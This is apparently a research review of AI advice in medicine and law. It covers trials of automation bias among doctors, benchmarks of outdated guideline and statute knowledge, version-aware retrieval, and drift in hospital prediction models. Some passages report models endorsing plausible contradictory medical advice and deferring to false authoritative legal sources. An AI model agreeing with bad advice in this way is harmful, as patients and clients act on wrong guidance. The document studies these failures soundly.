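Doctors know which symptoms matter and can judge an AI's reply, and they often do better with AI than without it, although results have varied. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2025 trial about managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. A 2026 trial found that AI improved diagnoses whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own view. Beating ordinary resources is a real benefit, as Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) stresses in its account of the patient care trial. But doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in any of the three trials.

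The randomised study in NOHARM helps explain why. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 101 generalist doctors to write plans for six cases each. The doctors used conventional references without AI for two cases, a chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and any resource they liked for the last two. The same grader scored the doctors' plans and the models'. Doctors wrote significantly better plans when they had access to AI, but these still scored well below the plans that leading models produced without a doctor.

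Many doctors barely used the assistant. In the 222 cases where they wrote to it, they sent 1.8 messages on average, and those who sent more did no better. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended an appropriate action that the doctor then left out of the plan. If the doctors had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they used it, because the doctors and the model made partly different mistakes.

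It is unclear how many of these omissions were errors of judgement. Some doctors may have disagreed with the specialists' ratings, lost patience with the exercise, or left out a step they took for granted. The comparison between doctors who used the assistant and those who ignored it is also weak evidence, because the doctors chose for themselves whether to use it, and those who did may simply be better doctors. The cases were also deliberately hard, since each had led a primary care doctor to ask a specialist for help. Generalists would presumably need less help with routine problems such as a sore throat.

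The result supports those who argue that AI's mistakes should be compared with human ones. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports similar evidence from a study in the journal *Science*, in which a language model outperformed doctors in several aspects of diagnostic reasoning, although one of the study's authors says that AI is in no way ready to replace them. But the result also weakens the assumption that a doctor in the loop will supply whatever the AI leaves out. These doctors often failed to use good advice that was on the screen, and when the AI omits something, the screen shows nothing to prompt them.

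### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can test whether doctors catch errors of commission by planting them in AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's normal advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six patients.

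The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors had no effect on scores for the three patients with sound advice, scores for the other three fell by about 28 points. The gap appeared even though consulting the AI was voluntary; about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

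The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Its error rate was also artificial, so the trial could understate automation bias in everyday use. Doctors who notice one bad answer out of six may become suspicious of the rest, but they may stop checking an assistant that is wrong once a month. The trial could also overstate the bias, since the doctors had 75 minutes, no patient to examine and no colleague to ask.

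Explaining AI advice doesn't necessarily protect doctors from following it when it's wrong. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not fix this. Citations look more promising, since a doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a retrieval system for skin diseases that links its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

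CORA raised doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the doctor had started with the right answer and CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these cases, or 65%. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they believed that no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they believed that at least one did.

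That difference is large, but it comes from a small number of cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which citations looked convincing. They told doctors to judge the sources separately from the answer, but doctors already persuaded by a wrong answer may still have judged its sources more generously. In that case, the citations did not change their minds. Trusting citations is sensible for most answers, though it left the doctors exposed to the few wrong ones that came with a plausible source. When most of the doctors rating a question thought that a source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not.

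Other results look much more reassuring. In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made harm-causing errors by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. Part of the contrast with CORA comes from the denominator, because the lung trial's total includes observations in which the AI gave no wrong answer to adopt. Doctors gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 35% of the cases where that could happen (17 of 48), but in 2.3% of all decisions (17 of 736).

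Both ways of counting are legitimate. The share of all decisions in which people accepted wrong advice shows how much damage a system did at its error rate at the time. This share can be tiny for a system that is almost never wrong, even if its users would accept anything it told them. The share of wrong advice that people accept is therefore closer to what an operator needs to know in case the error rate rises.

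In January 2026, Lahore University of Management Sciences began a trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with a planned enrolment of 50 participants. It tests whether doctors are less likely to accept wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1 when they see the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Another option is to have a second model review the first model's advice. In NOHARM, review by a different model improved plans by 2.6 points more than self-review did, probably because different models make partly different mistakes. But the order of the models mattered, and a weak final reviewer could make a good plan worse.

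### Law students and people seeking legal advice

Experiments on legal users have mostly measured the quality of their work and their trust in AI, and provide less evidence about whether they catch errors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval. Both AI tools improved the quality of the work and made students more productive on most tasks. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis, but their work contained some hallucinations. Students using Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations in their work as students without AI.

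This is a good result for retrieval and for AI assistance generally. It also shows that students missed some of o1-preview's fabrications. We can't calculate the share they missed from this study, because that would require counting the errors students noticed and removed as well as those they left in.

Lay people have less to check an answer against. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 participants on how people react to legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. In a separate experiment, though, participants could tell the two kinds of text apart more often than chance. The experiments measured willingness to act rather than action, and did not test whether people could tell right advice from wrong. But if people prefer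 the model's advice because of how it reads, a version with an outdated deadline would presumably appeal to them just as much.

### What one date can't show

The experiments with users took place over about two years, with very different models.

| Experiment | AI systems that people used | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August–October 2024 |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | o1-preview, Vincent AI | Published 2025 |
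| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | ChatGPT-4o, with planted errors | June–August 2025 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4; any tool in one arm | April 2026 |
| Chanda and colleagues | CORA, running on Llama-4 Scout | Published August 2026 |

The participants change down the table from the public to students to doctors, and the tasks change too, so the table doesn't show whether AI has become more useful to people. The age of the models is not a safe reason to dismiss the older results. GPT-4o already named a relevant condition almost every time in the Oxford scenarios, so more medical knowledge could have added little there. Asking the patient better questions might have helped a lot, but only a new trial with people could establish whether current models do this.

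A test on one date estimates A(0) but not how A(t) will change. Suppose two legal tools both answer 90% of questions correctly in June, but one looks up the current statute each time and the other relies on what its model learned in training. After a major reform in January, the second tool may keep giving the old rule. Researchers can detect this difference by deliberately varying the date, but not by asking more questions in June.

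A system may change while it is being tested. One company told Wu and colleagues that it had been updating its product when they tested it, and asked them to repeat the test. Wu and colleagues report both results. A hospital that buys a product because of a published score therefore can't be sure it is getting the version that was tested.

Repeating an old test can also give misleading results. Once researchers publish the questions, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which raises scores without improving the advice. Wu and colleagues released 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. To see how this kind of training would affect scores, they built two systems with access to the public cases. Both scored almost perfectly on those and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the other models in the study showed that pattern, but the check will work only while the private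 cases stay private.

The answer key also goes out of date, because the NOHARM ratings record what specialists thought best at the time. If a new guideline recommends a different drug, a model that follows it could lose marks for an error of commission, while a model that gives the old advice keeps a perfect score. The test can't detect the outdated advice until someone rates the affected actions again.

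Users also change over time. The doctors who resisted 65% of CORA's wrong answers were new to the system and had written down their own answers before seeing its answers. After a year of mostly good advice, they might check less or stop forming their own view first. Their skills might also fade with disuse, though establishing this would require observing doctors in practice. Doctors could then act on a larger share of the system's errors even if its accuracy stayed the same.

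## Tests with changing guidelines and changing law

A test can detect outdated advice only if the right answers to its questions have changed and whoever marks it knows which answer was right on which date. Few tests meet both conditions. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reviewed 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that only nine recorded which version of a statute an answer relied on. Five of those nine were recent studies of this problem. The same researchers' earlier test used Thai statutes as they stood in 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the law.

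### Two opposite errors

A model can apply an old rule to new facts, as when a chatbot tells a German tenant in 2025 that only a signed letter counts. It can also apply a new rule to old facts. In a Thai case from NitiBench+, a woman died and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model answered that the sister could have the money when given the current text, but gave the court's answer when given the 1999 text.

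Training a model on newer documents, or having it look up the latest text, helps with new facts but makes it more likely to apply the wrong rule to old ones. Lawyers regularly need old law because courts often decide cases under the law that applied when the events happened. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 51% cited law that has since changed, as did 67% of the Supreme Court decisions. Doctors mostly need the current guideline because they are treating patients now, but someone judging whether a patient received proper care in 2018 needs the guideline that applied then.

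### Successive versions of a guideline

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test, TempoMed-Bench, from successive versions of medical guidelines. They collected about 23,000 articles from a public archive, linked guidelines that the same organisation had issued on the same topic, and used language models to find where a newer version contradicted an older one. Each of the resulting 721 multiple-choice questions offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations that match neither, and "I don't know".

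GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and one of the two invented ones 2.9%. The outdated recommendation made up about five in six of its wrong choices, compared with the one in three expected from guessing among the wrong options. Part of the difference may be that the invented options were easier to rule out, but most of these mistakes look like the result of outdated knowledge rather than guessing. GPT-4o gave the outdated answer half as often as GPT-5, mainly because it answered "I don't know" to 37% of the questions.

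The models' accuracy declined gradually from older to newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the knowledge cutoff. A plausible reason, according to Guan, Jin and colleagues, is that the training data contain less text about the newer recommendations, as with recently amended laws.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) gives direct evidence for this explanation. The study used reviews from Cochrane, which summarises the research on medical questions and updates its reviews as new trials appear. The titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of newer ones in the public training data of the model OLMo 2. On 16,501 questions drawn from the reviews, models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The models' cutoffs were in 2023, so most of these later reviews came out early enough to be in their training data.

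A subset called MedChangeQA contains the 512 questions on which Cochrane's verdict had changed. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but its 2019 successor concluded that they may. Eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough information) would give the outdated one 33% of the time, and the models' scores on the current verdicts were also close to what guessing would produce. MedChangeQA therefore shows that these models were unreliable on contested medical questions, but not that they had memorised the old answers.

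In one study, accuracy did differ sharply by training cutoff. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* uses 363 questions on treatment advice that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guidelines. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all scored over 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data predate the second version, scored much lower. These older models were also weaker in general, so their cutoffs may explain only part of the gap.

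COVID-19 is probably an exception, because so many people wrote about its treatment that new advice entered the training data quickly. Consistent with this, GPT-4o scored over 90% on the COVID-19 questions but chose the current answer for only 45% of those in TempoMed-Bench, whose guidelines include one on obesity treatment in Korea. Operators therefore can't assume that a model that does well on a famous guideline knows the recent changes to an obscure one.

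Patients and doctors may also propose an outdated treatment and ask whether it is right. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DriftMedQA, a set of 4,290 patient scenarios. The scenarios present 195 recommendations on HIV and diabetes, along with a contradictory version of each. GPT-4o endorsed the current advice 90% of the time but rejected the contradictory advice only 40% of the time. A model that agreed with everything would endorse all the current advice and reject none of the contradictory advice, so the 90% figure means little on its own. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the contradictory advice.

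The contradictory versions, which the researchers call "pseudo-outdated", never appeared in any real guideline. DriftMedQA therefore measures how readily a model agrees with plausible bad advice, but gives little evidence of whether it retains real guidelines that have since been replaced.

### Giving the model the new guideline

Letting models search for new guidelines has produced uneven gains in medicine, though it should help if their outdated advice comes from old training data. Guan, Jin and colleagues connected GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 to two systems that search the medical literature. GPT-5's score on current recommendations rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one system and fell to 76.6% with the other, while GPT-4.1's moved by about a point either way. The largest gain was 14 points, on questions about what an earlier guideline had said, but it brought GPT-5 to only 52%. In one failure the researchers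 examined, the system retrieved the right guideline along with other web pages, and the model's answer was wrong.

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models without search on 1,709 guideline revisions. For each revision, the models received the old recommendation together with evidence from the guideline that replaced it, and were asked for updated advice. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised the revision in 98.0% of its answers and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but fully incorporated the change in only 77.9%.

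Outdated advice remaining in the answers explains little of this shortfall. The researchers studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, most closely. Outdated content remained in 5.9% of its answers, while 41.5% failed to incorporate the revision fully. Common failures included omitting a condition that decides which patients qualify for a treatment, or misstating how strongly the guideline recommends it. When the researchers told the model to prioritize the new evidence, outdated content fell to 4.3%, but the share of complete answers hardly changed.

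Two clinicians assessed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision, including 61 that they considered clinically wrong. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably be lower, and the sample deliberately included extra cases of certain kinds of revision. GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and marked the answers, so a single misreading could affect all three steps. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, because the clinicians judged 52.0% of the answers complete, while GPT-5 judged 57.3% of the same answers complete.

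If a model named the guideline behind its advice, a doctor could catch some outdated advice by checking the guideline's date. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs’ Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues tested eight models in conversations based on 32,155 recommendations. The models correctly detected 71% to 90% of the recommendations but gave the right guideline title for only 4% to 30%. When a model answers from memory, a doctor may therefore be unable to tell which edition of a guideline the advice reflects, even if the advice is good.

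### Old and new rules in German law

The German test by Prior and colleagues covers both errors. A language model wrote 697 questions based on successive versions of six statutes, and legal experts kept 312. The experts often rejected questions because the amendment had changed only the wording or because the old and new rules led to the same result. Of those kept, 115 require a rule that changed after the tested models' cutoff, and 197 require a rule that has since been replaced. The table shows how often models reached the right outcome on questions about a single provision. Where it gives two figures, they are for two ways of searching the statutes.

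| Rule needed | Model | From memory | With web search | With version-aware retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| New | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| Old | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Old | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| Old | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would give the right outcome about half the time. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 did worse than that on the new rules. The experts had kept only questions where the old rule gives the wrong answer, so a model that confidently applies the old rule should do worse than guessing. ChatGPT-5.1's reasoning from memory was never fully correct, and it never used the option to say that it lacked the information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 used that option for 22 of the 115 questions, which partly explains its lower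 score.

Version-aware retrieval restricts the search to the law that applied on the relevant date. In this study, a program extracts the date of the events from the question, and the model names the statute that is likely to apply. The program then removes all versions of the statute's provisions that were not in force on that date. It searches the remaining provisions either by similarity of meaning or by having the model choose from the table of contents, and the model answers from the full text of the provisions found. The two search methods did about equally well. Accuracy dropped substantially without the date filter, so ordinary retrieval would not have done as well.

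Even with version-aware retrieval, fewer than half of ChatGPT-5.1's answers on the new rules had fully correct reasoning. This matters more to a lawyer, who has to defend the reasoning in court, than to a tenant who may need only the outcome. Questions that involved several provisions were usually harder. In one, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped damages at €1 million, but the cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies today's law would wrongly award the full €1.2 million. On questions of this type, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 26% of the time from memory and 74% to 79% of the time with version-aware retrieval.

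A date filter can still pick the wrong rule. The test questions mention a date, but a tenant may not, and the system would then have to ask for one. The version in force on a given date also does not always apply. During 2025, for example, filtering by date alone would have picked the wrong text for many older German commercial leases.

Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers. Prior and colleagues had a legal expert independently mark 192 of them. Agreement between the expert and the model was 0.86 out of 1 on outcomes but only 0.55 on whether the answer relied on the right provisions, so the outcome figures in the table are more trustworthy than the study's figures for legal basis.

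### The French tax test

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, use the standard rate of French corporate income tax to illustrate the problem. The rate was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and it has been 25% since 2022. All these rates come from article 219 of the tax code, which kept its number as its content changed. In their illustration, a model that answers from memory gives the 2018 rate as 25%. A retrieval system that holds only the current code gives the same wrong answer, with a genuine citation to the right article. A system that holds every version of the code retrieves the 2018 text and answers 33⅓%.

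For a company with a taxable profit of €1 million, the mistake would understate the tax by about €83,000. A lawyer who looked up article 219 in the current code would find a rate of 25% and might conclude that the answer was right.

The researchers put the full test of 209 questions to eleven models. On average, the models answered 3.0% correctly from memory, 2.7% with the current version of the right article, and 98.3% with version-aware retrieval. The two low figures do not measure how often AI gets French tax law wrong, because the researchers dropped every question that any model answered correctly in any of four attempts from memory. They also dropped questions whose answer still appears in the current law, with one exception, so retrieval from the current code could almost never supply the answer. Cymbler and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also chose obscure thresholds and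 tariffs over well-known figures such as the corporate tax rate, which leading models tend to know.

The 98.3% is more informative because the selection made the questions harder. Every model scored at least 95%, including freely downloadable ones that answered almost none of the questions correctly from memory. When the researchers supplied the right article and changed only its version, the average score rose from 2.7% to 99.1%. On questions like these, the text supplied affects accuracy far more than the choice of model.

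But the questions suited this method. Each gave a date, 84% gave the article number, and the answer was a figure that the model could copy from the text. This probably explains much of the gap between 98.3% in the French test and 83% in the German one, which required the model to apply a rule to a set of facts. Outsiders can't rerun the whole system because the retriever is proprietary, but they can check its recorded answers. The marking method is a strength. A simple program checked for the right article and figure, because an AI judge might have accepted the current figure from its training data as correct.

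### How much the wrong version matters

A model that knows both versions of a law may still choose the wrong one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou et al., 2026) examined this with 51,956 Chinese court judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, and the researchers balanced the set so that half of the cases fell under the old law. They gave nine models the facts and claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied, and in which version. The score was the number of correct provisions divided by the number that either the model or the court had listed. A model that found two of the court's three provisions and added an irrelevant one would score 2/4, or 50%.

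All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old law. Most of the errors came from citing the Civil Code where an older statute governed. Yet when shown a provision, the models correctly identified whether it came from the Civil Code or an older statute at least 88% of the time. They also scored above 80% on questions about when the new code applies. Much of the problem was therefore that the models were failing to apply information they already had. A short hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from roughly 13% to 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to 10%. Giving models more time to reason rarely helped.

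However, models do not always favour the newest rule. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes a test in which models had to recite Chinese legal provisions as they stood in 13 versions between 2000 and 2025. They did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on older and newer ones. Together with the medical results, this suggests that models tend to give the version that appeared most often in their training data. They would therefore give the old rule after a recent amendment, and often a newer rule than the one that applied when a 15-year-old dispute began.

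NitiBench+ provides a better estimate than the French test of how much the wrong version of a law affects answers in ordinary cases, because the French researchers selected questions where the wrong version would lead to a wrong answer. It has 1,670 items from real Thai court decisions, and AI judges mark the answers from 0 to 10 using the rubric for the Thai bar examination. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the correct sections of the law, once as they stood at the time of the decision and once as they stand today. With today's text, the average score fell by 0.25 points where the section had been amended and by 0.79 points where it had been repealed.

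In cases with amended sections, the share of answers that agreed with the court fell only from 59.2% to 57.6%. Many amendments don't affect the point in dispute, and a case usually depends on several provisions as well as the facts. Changes that left the relevant rule intact caused no loss, whereas changes to the rule itself caused a loss of 0.45 points. One of these changes altered a single cross-reference in the Bankruptcy Act and removed the protection that a buyer had relied on. An operator therefore can't judge whether an amendment matters by how much text it changes.

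Checking citations would hardly have revealed the problem, because when the rule had changed, the models' answers got worse but still cited nearly the same sections. The stronger models also lost more from reading the wrong version. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13 models, lost 1.35 points on repealed sections. It presumably made better use of the text it received, which hurt its answers when the text was wrong.

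### Overruled precedents

A precedent can lose its force when a later court overrules it, even though no one has amended a text. Lawyers check for this with citators, services that record how later decisions have treated a case. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognise an overruling when they read one. They gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that had overruled earlier decisions and asked which decisions each opinion overruled. Across 236 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%.

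The opinions are long, with a median of about 17,600 words, and they discuss many cases that remain good law. Models sometimes named one of these cases, or named only one of several overruled cases. When asked instead whether the opinion had overruled a particular case, GPT-5 wrongly answered no in 55 of 236 examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro more often answered that it did not know, which is safer for a lawyer who will then look the case up. Both models always rejected the suggestion that the earlier case had overruled the later one, so they did not simply confuse the order of events.

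GPT-5 was right on 82% of the overrulings since 1954 but 35% of those before 1882, although the older group contains only 17 examples. The answer was always in the text, so the test measures reading rather than outdated knowledge. The result also matters for retrieval, because a system could find the decision that overturned a precedent and still present the precedent as valid. Both models date from 2025, and current models may read long opinions better.

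### Will newer models or web search solve the problem?

Most of the models in these tests are no longer current, and newer ones do much better. In November 2026, Akarajaradwong and colleagues reported results for 33 models on 500 unpublished NitiBench+ items. From memory alone, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.19 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.90. The best open-weight model scored only 6.39, even when it could search the law in force at the time of each case. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory without inventing any.

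The leading models also gained little from better sources. Searching the law in force raised Claude Fable 5.1 from 7.40 to 7.78, and none of the five best models scored much above 8 even when the researchers supplied the sections the court had relied on. About seven in ten items in the full benchmark involve at least one provision that has since been amended or repealed, and the 500 items have a similar mix. The best models therefore seem to know a good deal of superseded Thai law and to apply it to the right cases. This is the strongest evidence that models apply new law to old facts less often as their general ability improves.

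It provides much less evidence about new facts. A newer model learns the amendments that its predecessor missed, but the law continues to change after its own cutoff. Past court decisions are also a poor source of questions about rules that have just changed. The experiment with the wrong version of the text covered only the 13 weaker models, so it is unknown how much worse the newest ones would perform if a search tool gave them an outdated or inapplicable provision.

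In medicine, the results of Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models incorporate guideline revisions better, but still often incompletely. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, fully incorporated far more revisions than the small open-weight models, yet more than a fifth of its answers were incomplete even when it was given the new guideline. Moving from the 4-billion-parameter to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 raised the share of complete answers by less than five percentage points.

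Web search can supply rules from after the cutoff, but how much it helps depends heavily on the model. In the German test, it improved Claude Sonnet 3.7's results on new rules by 39 percentage points and ChatGPT-5.1's by only 7. On old rules, it helped Claude Opus 4.5 greatly and ChatGPT-5.2 not at all. With web search, models scored 20 to 24 points higher on questions about events after October 2014 than on questions about earlier events, probably because search engines tend to return the current version of a statute. None of these studies tested the models of late 2026 with open web search on recently amended rules, so the German figures may understate what those models can do.

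Search also exposes a model to outdated pages. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models. This safeguard takes little effort for anyone who controls the document collection, but it requires a reliable record of what replaced what, and when. If no such record exists, a language model may be unable to reconstruct it. The same paper reports research in which models had to produce the current text of a statute from the instructions in amending laws. They got it exactly right 50% of the time for a single amendment and 21% of the time for a chain of amendments.

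### Why sources help more in medicine

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) compared medical and legal models on their knowledge, use of sources, confidence, and response to altered information. Verified sources reliably helped the medical models. The legal models struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones, and larger models were more likely to defer to a false source that looked authoritative. The researchers' explanation is that a medical claim stays true as long as the evidence supports it, whereas a legal claim depends on whether the authority behind it is valid in a given place and time.

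The design limits how far this result applies to real products. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* used multiple-choice questions and gave the models their sources instead of letting them search, as its limitations section acknowledges. Other studies also make the contrast less clear. In DriftMedQA, retrieval improved every model's endorsement of current advice but made two small models worse at rejecting bad advice. In the French test, legal sources helped a great deal.

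These findings are compatible if the hard part in law is deciding whether a source applies. Molfetta and colleagues left that decision to the model, while the French system made it beforehand by checking dates. Software can do this because the French government publishes a start and end date for every version of every article.

Medicine has no equivalent record for guidelines. Guan, Jin and colleagues had to use language models to work out which guideline had replaced which and where the two disagreed, and they could compare only guidelines with freely available full text. A hospital that wanted version-aware retrieval for guidelines would first have to build such a record and have clinicians check it. None of the medical studies described here tested such a system, so its benefit to patients is unknown.

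## What happened to deployed systems over time

Records from deployed systems can reveal the effects of changes that nobody planned for, such as a pandemic or a new laboratory kit, whereas tests with amended laws and revised guidelines cover changes that researchers picked in advance. Hospital prediction models have the longest records. Chatbots have been in use for only a few years, and the companies that run them rarely learn what happened to a patient or tenant after the chatbot gave advice.

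### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known poor result for a medical model in use does not show that the model degraded. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients. Random alerts at that rate would have missed 82% of cases, so the scores provided some information, but not much.

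The Epic Sepsis Model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Epic's own fact sheet listed a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model identified only 7% of the patients whose sepsis clinicians had missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

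The Michigan study can't show a decline because it had no earlier period in which the model did well there. Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. The study used criteria from US public health agencies, while Epic had used a definition based on treatment. The model also took antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment, making it look accurate without giving the doctor new information. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

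Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Both versions scored the same patients, but only the new one triggered alerts. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the visits that the new version flagged involved sepsis, about twice the old version's share.

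Here the advice improved after the model changed. It is unknown how long the improvement lasts, because each health system had just tuned the new version on its own records. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, who made up as many as 30% of sepsis cases at one site. The threshold score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its nurses too many alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

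### Models that still rank patients well but misstate their risk

In studies of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, prediction models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. Later work has mostly confirmed this pattern. Guan and colleagues describe one of the kidney injury studies, which followed seven models over nine years. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis based on admissions to US veterans' hospitals, reports the same pattern for deaths within 30 days. Random forests and neural networks, which can fit more complicated relationships, drifted less than regressions. These studies ran models on old records, so no doctor had acted on the predictions.

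In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems that doctors were using at one large healthcare organisation. The systems ran for 18 to 24 months with no changes to the models or their alert thresholds. The table compares their results before deployment with those from the seventh month onwards. The calibration slope shows how well the predicted differences in risk between patients, measured in log-odds, match the real ones. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope of 0.71 means the real differences are only 71% as large as the model predicts.

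| System | AUC before | AUC after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: 30-day outcomes from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the AUCs of systems A and B fell by only 0.01, but their slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed the problem months late. System D's ranking of patients deteriorated more than any other system's, but its slope deteriorated the least.

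Kopanitsa found that calibration worsened as more inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results, were missing or late. The decline had little to do with changes in patients' age or sex. These are correlations in four anonymised systems from one organisation. Successful treatment could also explain part of the decline. Systems A and B, which lost the most calibration, prompt staff to act on high scores, while C and D do not interrupt staff. If staff prevented some of the predicted events, the models would appear to overstate the risk, as in the septic shock example. However, calibration was only weakly related to how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts. This does not rule out the explanation, because an acknowledged alert may not lead to treatment that works.

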